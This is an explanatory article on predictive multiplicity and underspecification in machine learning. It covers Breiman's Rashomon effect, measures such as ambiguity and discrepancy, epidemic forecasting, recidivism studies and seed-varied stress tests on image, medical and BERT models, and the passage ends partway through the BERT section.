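# Predictive multiplicity and underspecification among equally well-fit models

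## How can two models fit the same data equally well and still differ?

Predictive multiplicity and underspecification are machine learning terms for two related facts: a training procedure can often return many different models that score about the same on every ordinary test, and those models can disagree about particular cases, especially cases unlike those in the data. Statisticians had noticed this by the 1980s. Interest revived around 2020. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) named the disagreement and proposed ways to measure it, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traced failures of deployed models to it. The same difficulty arises for a model meant to copy a person or another model. If many different copies match the original on the test, a good match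 does not by itself identify the right one.

A model is a function that takes an input x (a photograph, a patient's record, a stretch of text) and returns an output y (a label, a risk score, the next word). It has adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and developers train it by searching for values that make a loss small. The loss is a penalty for the gap between the model's output and the recorded answer. It is the squared difference if the answer is a number, or one point per wrong label. The risk is the average loss over all the data the source could supply. Developers can't compute the risk directly because they have only a sample of that data, so they train on one part of the sample and estimate the risk on another part, called the held-out data.

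The held-out data come from the same source as the training data, called the training distribution. A good held-out score is therefore evidence of little beyond how well the model will perform on future inputs of the same kind. Inputs are called shifted if they come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner, or are of a kind that the training distribution almost never produces.

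A training run also depends on choices that the data do not settle. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the size of a network or the step size in the search. The random seed is a number that determines the run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. It classes the seed as arbitrary because its relation to the finished model is indeterminate and developers usually learn its effect only after training.

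In imitation training, the recorded answers come from a target, which can be a person, a process or another model. The imitator is the model that learns to reproduce the target's outputs, and imitation loss is the average mismatch between the two. When the target is a model, this is called distillation, and the target and imitator are called the teacher and the student. Training works the same way whatever the target is, and imitation loss covers only the inputs on which the two were compared.

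### Breiman's Rashomon effect

A class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error rate. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which witnesses to the same incident testify in court, report the same facts and tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman described nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. He complained that most of his colleagues assumed a simple formula for the inside of the box, fitted its coefficients to data and then read the coefficients as facts about nature. The Rashomon effect was one of his reasons for thinking that the coefficients could not be read this way.

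Breiman's easiest example is a regression in which the analyst wants the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of them come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. Breiman prints three such equations. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. Each equation would give the analyst a different answer about which variables matter, and the differences in error are almost no reason to prefer one.

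Other kinds of model behaved the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the data and regrew a decision tree, he could get quite a different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the small random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He gives no further detail about the neural network result, so it is suggestive but anecdotal.

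Breiman proposed judging a model by giving it the same inputs that nature receives and comparing the outputs. The closer the outputs, the better the model emulates nature. This is essentially imitation loss with nature as the target. But Breiman also reported that many different models pass this test about equally well. He could accept this because he wanted predictions and did not claim to know nature's internal mechanism. It is a problem for someone who wants a faithful copy, which requires more than accurate predictions.

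Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, regards the effect as very real for a wide variety of datasets but ties it to noise, meaning that the same input can go with different outcomes. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, whereas a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She thinks the effect may be weaker for problems of the second kind, in which she includes computer vision and language. Arithmetic supports her view, because when two classifiers disagree about a label, at least one of them is wrong. Two classifiers that each err on 1 per cent of inputs can therefore disagree on at most 2 per cent. Marx and colleagues prove a bound of this type. But the bound applies only where the error has been measured. A low test error does not limit disagreement on shifted inputs, where D'Amour and colleagues found that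 image classifiers differing only in their random seed diverged. Rudin's restriction therefore looks right for ordinary test inputs, but it gives little assurance that models will agree on unusual ones.

### The Rashomon set

Later researchers turned Breiman's remark into a definition. Let F be the class of models under consideration, f* the model in F with the lowest risk, and ε (epsilon) a small margin. The Rashomon set is then

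R(ε) = { f in F : risk(f) ≤ risk(f*) + ε },

that is, every model in the class whose risk exceeds the lowest by no more than ε. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a drop of 1 to 3 per cent in accuracy as a typical margin. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) separates the true Rashomon set, which uses the risk as above, from an empirical one, which uses the average loss on the dataset in hand. Only the empirical set is open to inspection. There are other variants: *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures the margin from a reference model that the analyst fixes in advance.

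Marx and colleagues allow a margin, rather than keeping only the best model, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment. They argue that a small difference therefore doesn't justify ruling a model out, and they would choose ε large enough that the set probably includes whichever model will do best in use.

Membership also depends on the model class F. A Rashomon set of linear models excludes every decision tree, however accurate. Membership depends, too, on what counts as performing equally well. Ganesh and colleagues object that most studies fix the model class or the dataset and compare models by loss alone, although developers may also change how they clean the data or select models on other criteria. Their definition uses a list of performance measures, each with its own threshold, and puts two models in the same set if they are within that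 threshold of each other on every measure. This definition is looser but closer to how developers choose a model.

### Neighbouring notions

Four terms in this literature overlap enough to cause confusion, and writers do not always keep them apart.

The Rashomon effect can occur even when the models agree on every case in the data. Suppose that in a bank's records, the people who own houses are exactly the people who have savings accounts. One model approves house owners and another approves people with savings accounts. They make the same decision on every record but base it on different variables.

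Predictive multiplicity requires conflicting predictions for the same input. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points at the four corners of a square, 25 to a corner. The points at (0,0) and (1,1) are negative, and those at (0,1) and (1,0) are positive. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers achieve this, each getting a different corner wrong. All are 75 per cent accurate, but any two disagree on 50 points, and all four agree on none. The choice of model therefore affects outcomes for individuals in the data, whereas in the bank example it affects no one in the existing records.

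Underspecification is a property of the procedure that produces a model. D'Amour and colleagues call a machine-learning pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. For example, suppose the answer in a regression is always twice x1, and a second variable, x2, equals x1 in every row of the training data. A model of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 fits perfectly whenever w1 + w2 = 2. Gradient descent, the standard method of improving weights by small downhill steps, ends at the weights (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), at (2, 0) if it starts from (1, −1), and at (0, 2) if it starts from (−1, 1). On a shifted input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, these three models return 1, 2 and 0 respectively. The data and the class of models determine the set of perfect fits, and the procedure selects one of them. A developer could always start from (0, 0) and get (1, 1) every time, but the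 choice of that rule would still be arbitrary.

(Usage varies. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reserves "underspecification" for data with too little information in them and lists the randomness of training as a separate cause. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) keeps to the sense that D'Amour and colleagues gave the word and counts the data, the preprocessing, the class of models, the optimiser and the validation protocol all as parts of the pipeline.)

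A model's weights are non-identifiable when even unlimited data could not determine them. If x1 and x2 are equal in every row the source can supply, we can learn only that their weights add up to 2, however many rows we collect. If they differ in one row out of 10,000, unlimited data would determine both weights. But a sample of 500 rows has about a 95 per cent chance of containing no such row, and training on a sample without one leaves the individual weights as undetermined as before. A problem can therefore be identifiable in principle while the pipeline used in practice is underspecified. A separate mathematical literature examines which problems are identifiable.

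Underspecification differs from a more familiar reason that models fail in use, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors' judgement that the image alone might lack, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images. Every model that scores as well as possible must therefore use the ink, and loses that information on unmarked skin. Retraining with another seed does not help. With underspecification, some of the well-fit models may behave properly on shifted inputs while others do not, even though their held-out scores are equally good.

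The two explanations can be tested by retraining the same pipeline several times and evaluating the resulting models on shifted inputs. If all the models get worse by about the same amount, the conflict is structural. A wide spread in their performance suggests underspecification, and a real system may well show both. Addressing a structural conflict means using different data, for instance from several environments, or accepting a lower test score. With underspecification, the Rashomon set may already contain a good model, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering the pipeline towards it need not reduce held-out accuracy.

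### The first weeks of an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues open their examples with a simulated epidemic. It suits the purpose because the usual excuse for a bad forecast, that the model was too simple for the world, does not apply: the equations that generate the data are the equations that the forecaster fits. They are those of the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

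dS/dt = −β·S·I/N,  dI/dt = β·S·I/N − I/D,  dR/dt = I/D.

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation simplifies to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)·I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from the early case counts, but they give us almost no information about β and D separately.

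Clum (2020), in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, says that the difference between the two rates governs the short run, while the long run depends on their ratio. That ratio is the basic reproductive number R0 = β·D, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/R0, and from this *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) derives the share of the population infected at the peak. For an outbreak that starts from very few cases, that share is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, which depends only on R0.

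Three pairs of values, all with a growth rate of 0.3 a day, show how far apart the two can lie:

| β (per day) | D (days) | Growth rate β − 1/D | R0 = β·D | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 40.3% |
| 0.31 | 100 | 0.3 | 31 | 85.7% |

In a city of a million people with ten cases on day 0, each pair gives about 200 current cases on day 10. At the peak, the first pair gives 29,000 current cases and the third gives 857,000. With the growth rate held at 0.3, R0 equals 1 + 0.3·D, so a longer infectious period (D) means a larger epidemic after the same early growth. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) shows the same effect at less extreme values, with reproductive numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 all fitting one early growth rate.

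D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to the early part of a simulated outbreak by gradient descent on the squared error. Two of the fitted models matched the observed infections identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, because the search had started from different values of D. When the researchers drew the starting values from a different distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed too. This should concern anyone who hopes to solve the problem by running the fit many times and reporting the spread, since part of that spread comes from the forecaster's choice of starting values.

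In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) point out that the model is structurally identifiable, meaning that noise-free counts would fix both parameters. This holds even before the peak, because the pool of susceptible people shrinks slightly faster under one pair of values than under another. In the city above, the first curve is about 6 or 7 per cent below the other two by day 20, but real counts are often too noisy to show a gap that small. Melikechi and colleagues simulated 1,000 noisy versions of one epidemic with a true R0 of 3. The fitted values lay close to the line on which β − 1/D stays constant, and the fitted R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. They call this a failure of practical identifiability.

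Waiting for more data helps, though perhaps too late to be useful. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) found that estimates of the recovery rate settle only when the observations include later phases of an outbreak. In the same simulations, some confidence intervals were fairly narrow but missed the true value, so a fit can be ambiguous without wide intervals to show it. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar problem beyond epidemics, with equally accurate time-series models that forecast different trajectories.

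Even in this very favourable case for imitation, where the imitator has the target's own equations and has matched the target almost perfectly so far, its forecast of the peak can be wrong by a factor of about thirty. Epidemiologists who advise governments address this by using evidence that the case counts do not contain. Data on the course of the virus in individual patients help them estimate D, and surveys of who meets whom help them estimate β. Once they know that people stay infectious for ten days, only the middle row of the table fits a growth rate of 0.3.

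## How is disagreement among equally good models measured?

The epidemic forecasts differ by a factor of about thirty, and anyone can see that without a special measure. Disagreement between classifiers is harder to summarise because each output may be only a yes or a no. What matters then is how many people would get a different answer from another model, and who they are. Marx and colleagues count this in two ways. Both counts start from a baseline h0, the model the developer would otherwise deploy, and compare it with every model h in the Rashomon set R(ε), whose members all have an error within ε of the best:

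discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of [ (1/n) · Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h0(xᵢ)] ]

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σ [ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h0(xᵢ)] ]

The sums run over the n people in the dataset, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer swapped the baseline for a single rival. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival's prediction differs from the baseline's, and that rival can vary from person to person.

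Suppose three classifiers make predictions about ten people. Classifier A is wrong only about person 1, B only about person 2, and C only about person 3, so all three are 90 per cent accurate. With A as the baseline, switching to B changes the predictions for persons 1 and 2, and switching to C changes them for persons 1 and 3. Each switch changes two of the ten predictions, so discrepancy is 20 per cent. Three people's predictions change under at least one switch, so ambiguity is 30 per cent. Adding seven more classifiers, each wrong only about a different one of the remaining seven people, leaves discrepancy at 20 per cent but raises ambiguity to 100 per cent, because everyone's prediction now depends on which model the developer picks.

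### A ceiling on disagreement

The limit on how far two accurate classifiers can disagree follows from an exact formula. Two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on just those inputs where one is wrong and the other is right. If the first errs on a share e1 of the inputs, the second on a share e2, and both err together on a share b, then

disagreement = e1 + e2 − 2b.

Disagreement therefore never exceeds e1 + e2, or 2e if both classifiers have the same error e. For a whole Rashomon set, Marx and colleagues show that discrepancy is at most 2·risk(h0) + ε, with discrepancy and risk computed on the same data. In the ten-person example, no two classifiers share an error, so b is zero and disagreement reaches its maximum of 20 per cent. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each additional model can add a conflict over a different person.

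The same argument applies to imitators, with the target's output in place of the right answer. Two imitators that each differ from the target on 3 per cent of test inputs can differ from each other on at most 6 per cent.

On shifted inputs, the error rate e may be much higher. If it were 40 per cent, the ceiling on disagreement would be 80 per cent, and at 50 per cent or more, any level of disagreement would be possible. Developers often have no labels for such inputs, so they can't calculate e or the ceiling. They can still run both models and count the disagreements, which gives a lower bound on the models' errors. If the two models disagree on 30 per cent of the shifted inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 30 per cent, so at least one model is wrong on 15 per cent or more. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, since both models may make the same mistakes.

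### Ranges of risk estimates

Lenders, doctors and judges often use a probability instead of a yes or a no. Counting changed decisions can then miss most of the disagreement. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, give an example of two models with almost the same loss that make identical yes-or-no predictions. For one person, the first model estimates a risk of 9.3 per cent and the second a risk of 40 per cent. (Risk here means the probability a model gives for one person, not the average loss.)

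Their remedy is to report the lowest and highest estimates that any near-optimal model g gives to person i, which they call the viable prediction range:

V(xᵢ) = [ min over g in R(ε) of g(xᵢ), max over g in R(ε) of g(xᵢ) ].

To find a person's range of viable estimates, researchers choose a target probability, say 70 per cent, and train the best model they can that gives the person an estimate at least that high. If the model's loss stays within the margin, 70 per cent is a viable estimate. They repeat this for a grid of probabilities above and below the baseline estimate, and for every person in the sample.

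Ambiguity and discrepancy carry over once the analyst decides how big a change counts as a conflict. Watson-Daniels and colleagues report results for a change of at least 20 percentage points and a margin of 1 per cent on the training loss:

| Dataset | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the apnoea result, nearly every patient's estimate could move by 20 points under some rival model, but no single rival moves more than about one patient in eighty that far. A developer who compared the baseline with one alternative would therefore conclude that the choice of model hardly mattered, even though it could substantially change almost any patient's estimate.

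Conflicts were more common where the classes overlapped. In simulated data, ambiguity rose from 1 to 21 per cent as the researchers made the two classes harder to separate, and the ambiguous cases tended to be unusual ones near the boundary. In the breast cancer data, everyone with a baseline estimate between 45 and 55 per cent was ambiguous at the settings the researchers used. The results also depended on how they defined "near-optimal". The apnoea data had the widest ranges when competing models had to match the baseline's loss, while the breast cancer data had the widest when the models had to rank patients by risk about as well as the baseline did.

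### Averages over pairs of models

A worst-case count doesn't distinguish between an input on which one model in a million differs from the rest and an input on which the models split evenly. Pairwise disagreement avoids this problem by taking the share of inputs on which two models differ and averaging it over all pairs in a collection. For the three classifiers above, it is 20 per cent.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define a version for individuals, which they call self-consistency. It is the probability that two models from the same training procedure, each trained on a different sample of the data, agree about a given person. If B models vote, B0 of them for "no" and B1 for "yes", the estimate is

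self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B·(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when many models split evenly. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a procedure can be perfectly self-consistent for a person yet always wrong about them.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. The news organisation ProPublica used these records of American defendants in 2016 to investigate a commercial risk score. About half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18 among the forests. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the prediction was close to a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues did not discard the less accurate forests first, so they measured a broader collection than a Rashomon set.

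Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, keep only models that meet an accuracy threshold. Their conflict ratio is the share of these models that give the minority prediction for a person. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and an analyst can count people with a ratio above 0.4, for example, separately from those for whom only one model disagrees with the rest.

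The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole model class that belongs to the Rashomon set, so it measures the set's size rather than how much its models disagree. A large ratio means that good models are common in the class, but they may still agree on every case, like the two bank models that relied on house ownership and savings accounts. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point, and so also measures ambiguity on held-out samples. It also compares which input features count most in models that reach the same decision, but cautions that a difference in these features does not prove that the models work by different mechanisms.

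### Searching the Rashomon set

All the worst-case measures require searching the Rashomon set, which may be infinite. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues use integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In this case, those unknowns are zeros and ones that record, for each person, whether the model is wrong or whether its prediction matches the baseline.

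To compute discrepancy, the solver finds the classifier that agrees with the baseline on the fewest people while keeping its error within the margin. Computing ambiguity takes a separate search for each person, in which the solver finds the classifier with the fewest errors among those that give that person the opposite of the baseline's prediction. If that classifier's error is within the margin, the person counts as ambiguous, because a competing model classifies them differently.

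If the solver finishes, its answer is exact, because it has proved that no linear classifier does better. If it runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds on the answer. Watson-Daniels and colleagues adapt the approach to logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities.

For some simple model classes, a computer can list the whole set. TreeFarms, the algorithm Frohnapfel and colleagues use as their reference, enumerates every sparse decision tree within the margin, provided that every input feature has a yes-or-no value. Similar methods exist for sets of if-then rules. Neither enumeration nor exact search is practical for a large neural network. Researchers can instead perturb a trained network, for instance by randomly switching off some of its units, or retrain it with new seeds, hyperparameters or samples of the data and keep the runs that score well.

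Exact search and full enumeration give the worst case within the model class, while retraining gives a typical case for one developer's procedure. Retraining can't overstate ambiguity, because the retrained models are only part of the Rashomon set and the models left out can only add conflicts. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that one conflict among retrained models is enough to show that a case is contested, but that a case may still be contested even if they all agree.

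Measured disagreement can fall far short of the true level if the trained models resemble one another. Frohnapfel and colleagues simulated data in which half the points lay in a region where the label was effectively random, so good models should split evenly there. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying the seed and settings, but the trees still made similar predictions in that region. A set of just 200 trees, each trained on 800 points drawn at random from those 8,000, came much closer to the true level of disagreement. At least for trees, adding more seeds was therefore a poor substitute for varying the data.

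Averages such as the conflict ratio can be too high or too low. Enumeration weights every model equally, however unlikely a developer is to end up with it, whereas retraining weights each model by how often the procedure produces it. An auditor needs a worst-case measure to find out whether any acceptable model would have released a prisoner. Estimating how much luck was involved in the actual decision requires the weights from retraining.

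### Predicting who will reoffend

Marx and colleagues applied exact search to eight American datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, with a margin of 1 percentage point. Their main example uses COMPAS data on 5,380 people, with 18 features. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7 per cent of the training cases and 33.4 per cent of the test cases. Discrepancy was 17 per cent and ambiguity was 44 per cent. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

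A baseline error of 32.7 per cent would allow a discrepancy of up to 66.4 per cent, but the most discrepant rival differed from the baseline on only 16.8 per cent of the training cases. That rival erred on 33.6 per cent of the cases, so by the formula for disagreement, both models must have been wrong about roughly a quarter of the people. The discrepancy was far below the limit because the models shared most of their errors. They presumably did so because the available features explain little about why those people did or did not reoffend.

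On the same data, the measured disagreement depends heavily on how models are searched for. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights, instead of searching exactly, they found a discrepancy of 7 per cent and an ambiguity of 10 per cent. This method alone would have missed more than three-quarters of the ambiguity that the exact search found. Frohnapfel and colleagues got much closer to the full ambiguity on a yes-or-no version of COMPAS by varying both the data and the settings. Their 500 retrained trees gave an ambiguity of 48 per cent, against 52 per cent for the more than two million trees that TreeFarms listed. The two comparisons use different model classes, so they don't isolate the effect of varying the data, but they are consistent with the simulation.

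A newer study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), found less disagreement. It examined RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each, and built new scoring systems that add up whole-number points. They found 78 models within a margin of 1 per cent on the training data and tested them on the 1,881 releases of 2019. On average, two models agreed on 91 per cent of the cases, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent, although the points they gave to each feature varied widely. The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were near the cut-off.

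Singh and Castillo compare this with a lower bound they derive for average self-consistency. If r of K models are wrong about a case, r·(K − r) pairs of models disagree about it, and total disagreement is largest when the errors are spread evenly over the cases. For a large collection of models with average error L, the lower bound is about 1 − 2L(1 − L). With 78 models and an average error of 35 per cent, agreement could have been as low as 54 per cent. They conclude that having many good models does not necessarily make individual predictions severely arbitrary.

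That conclusion holds for the average, but the same result looks different when measured as ambiguity. If the models agreed unanimously on nearly 70 per cent of cases, then at least one model differed on about 30 per cent, which is well within the range that Marx and colleagues found. That share is a minimum, because it comes from only 78 models. Singh and Castillo say that their figure describes their training regime and that they did not establish whether some other acceptable model could flip a given prediction. They also required that worse indicators never lower a score and that error rates be similar across groups, and they suggest that these requirements may have removed some conflicting models. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because the Catalan result shows that typical agreement can be high even where a substantial minority of people could have received a different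 prediction.

Multiplicity may also affect some groups more than others, though not always the same groups. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9 per cent for African Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people. Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who measured changes in risk estimates for any rearrest, found 39 per cent for African Americans, 49 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Hispanic people.

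Researchers disagree about whether this arbitrariness wrongs the people affected or gives developers a useful choice. Cooper and colleagues consider it unfair to decide someone's case by what is in effect a coin toss, even if error rates are equal across groups, and they would have the system abstain when self-consistency is low. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the arbitrariness conflicts with the European Union's AI Act, which on their reading requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons. Other researchers, whose work they review, see an opportunity, because a developer with many equally accurate models can choose the simplest or the least discriminatory without losing accuracy. Singh and Castillo resolve the disagreement in the prisoner's favour by giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. Compared with their ordinary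 scoring models, this raised test accuracy from 64.6 to 71.2 per cent, but also raised the share of reoffenders whom the system missed from 17 to 31 per cent. A second criterion may still leave many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues narrowed the COMPAS models by how evenly their accuracy was spread across ethnic groups, 102 were still within 1 per cent of the best. Choosing a model for a good reason answers part of the complaint, but people whose outcome depends on which of those 102 the developer happens to keep can still object that nobody had a reason for the decision in their case.

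## How far apart are models that differ only in random seed on shifted inputs?

The models in the rearrest studies made predictions about people much like those in the training data. To measure how far models diverge on shifted inputs, researchers usually compare models that differ only in random seed. A developer has no reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 52, and so does not choose any behaviour that depends on the seed.

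### Retraining and stress testing

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same procedure in several fields. They trained a pipeline repeatedly, changing only something that should not matter, usually the seed, and checked that the resulting models scored about the same on held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that ordinary testing does not check. Some stress tests compare accuracy across subgroups of the usual test set, and others use data from a new source or deliberately corrupted inputs. A third type makes one controlled change to each input, such as replacing "man" with "woman", and measures how much the output changes.

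A spread in stress-test scores is not enough to establish underspecification, so D'Amour and colleagues examine three of its properties. First, they compare its size with the spread on held-out data or with the gap between different model designs. Second, they check whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. If the models with the best held-out scores also did best on the stress test, the models were not really equally good, and a developer could keep the top scorer. Third, they check whether the differences are systematic, because a small test set produces some spread by chance.

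### Photographs

The image experiments use ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, each with a different seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it, which means they trained them further on ImageNet. These 30 copies differed only in the seed and the type of random starting weights used for fine-tuning.

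One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds artificial damage such as blur to the ordinary test photographs, here at the most severe level. The other, ObjectNet, shows familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
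| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores among the ResNet-50 models is about twenty times as large on pixelated images as on undamaged ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs differ on average by about 2.7 points on pixelated images and 0.1 points on undamaged ones. Held-out accuracy did not predict which runs scored best on damaged images, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. A good score on one kind of damage also did not predict a good score on another.

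Still, the seed accounts for only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and choosing the best of the 50 seeds would recover only a few of them.

The ResNet-50 models in the table all score close to 25.9 per cent on ObjectNet, but models with equal accuracy can be right about different photographs. On average, two ResNet-50 models gave different labels to 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 24.5 per cent of the ordinary ImageNet photographs of objects that also appear in ObjectNet. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4 per cent on the ImageNet photographs to 25.3 per cent on ObjectNet.

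Part of that rise follows from lower accuracy alone. Models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and ObjectNet has many more such photographs. With many possible labels, two models can also be wrong in different ways, so the formula for yes-or-no classifiers needs a small change. If the models err on shares e1 and e2 of the inputs, both err on a share b, and both give the same wrong label on a share s, then

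disagreement = e1 + e2 − b − s.

The maximum rate of disagreement between two models is still e1 + e2, the sum of their error rates. For two ResNet-50 models, this is about 48 per cent on the whole ImageNet test set, where each errs on 24.1 per cent of the images. On ObjectNet each errs on 74.1 per cent, so the sum exceeds 100 per cent and the models could disagree on every image without violating the bound.

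Dividing disagreement by the error rate roughly allows for this. For ResNet-50, the ratio is 0.66 on the whole ImageNet test set, where disagreement is 16.0 per cent, and 0.69 on ObjectNet. For BiT, the ratios are 0.46 and 0.53. By this measure, most of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet comes from extra errors, and the models share their errors nearly as much as they do on ImageNet. This matters less to someone who relies on one of these models, because another seed would still have changed the label on about half of the ObjectNet photographs.

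D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether some models were really better than others on ObjectNet, by comparing the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell on models at random. Chance would rarely produce the spread on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and smaller still for BiT), but it could easily produce the spread on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT). For BiT, held-out accuracy partly predicted ObjectNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.47), so the model with the highest held-out accuracy would have been a slightly better choice than one picked at random.

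### Eyes, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks, differing only in random seed, to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the eye. They then tested the networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, a shift hospitals can face when they buy new equipment. The networks differed more on these images than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but in a test that allowed for the difference in size, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was about 7 in 1,000.

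Two of the ten networks were also almost equally well calibrated on each familiar camera, where calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of disease. On the new camera, their calibration clearly differed. A clinic therefore could not approve one network based on tests of another from the same pipeline.

The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Among ten networks, accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types and found that the extra variation was unlikely to be chance for one, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), and consistent with chance for the other three. One result of that strength in four tests is weak evidence, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

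Their study of kidney injury gives a better idea of how such models differ internally. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train and test 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with five seeds for each of three designs. All 15 had similar held-out scores. The researchers suspected the networks relied partly on hospital routine. For example, staff take most patients' blood in the morning, so a sample at another hour can mean a doctor is worried.

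To check, they shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more. Two networks of the same design, differing only in seed, both changed many of their decisions, but one was far more sensitive than the other, and the decisions they changed were mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data. Networks therefore did not need the time of day to fit the records, so this looks like underspecification rather than a structural conflict like the one with surgical ink.

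### Stereotypes in BERT

Language models go through two stages of training, each with its own seed. During pretraining, BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled dataset for a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the large version, which has 340 million parameters, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task.

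One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. On held-out data, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. For the stress test, the researchers measured how much the rated similarity of "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" changed when "man" replaced "woman". They did this for many professions and correlated the changes with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation, but across the 100 models the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

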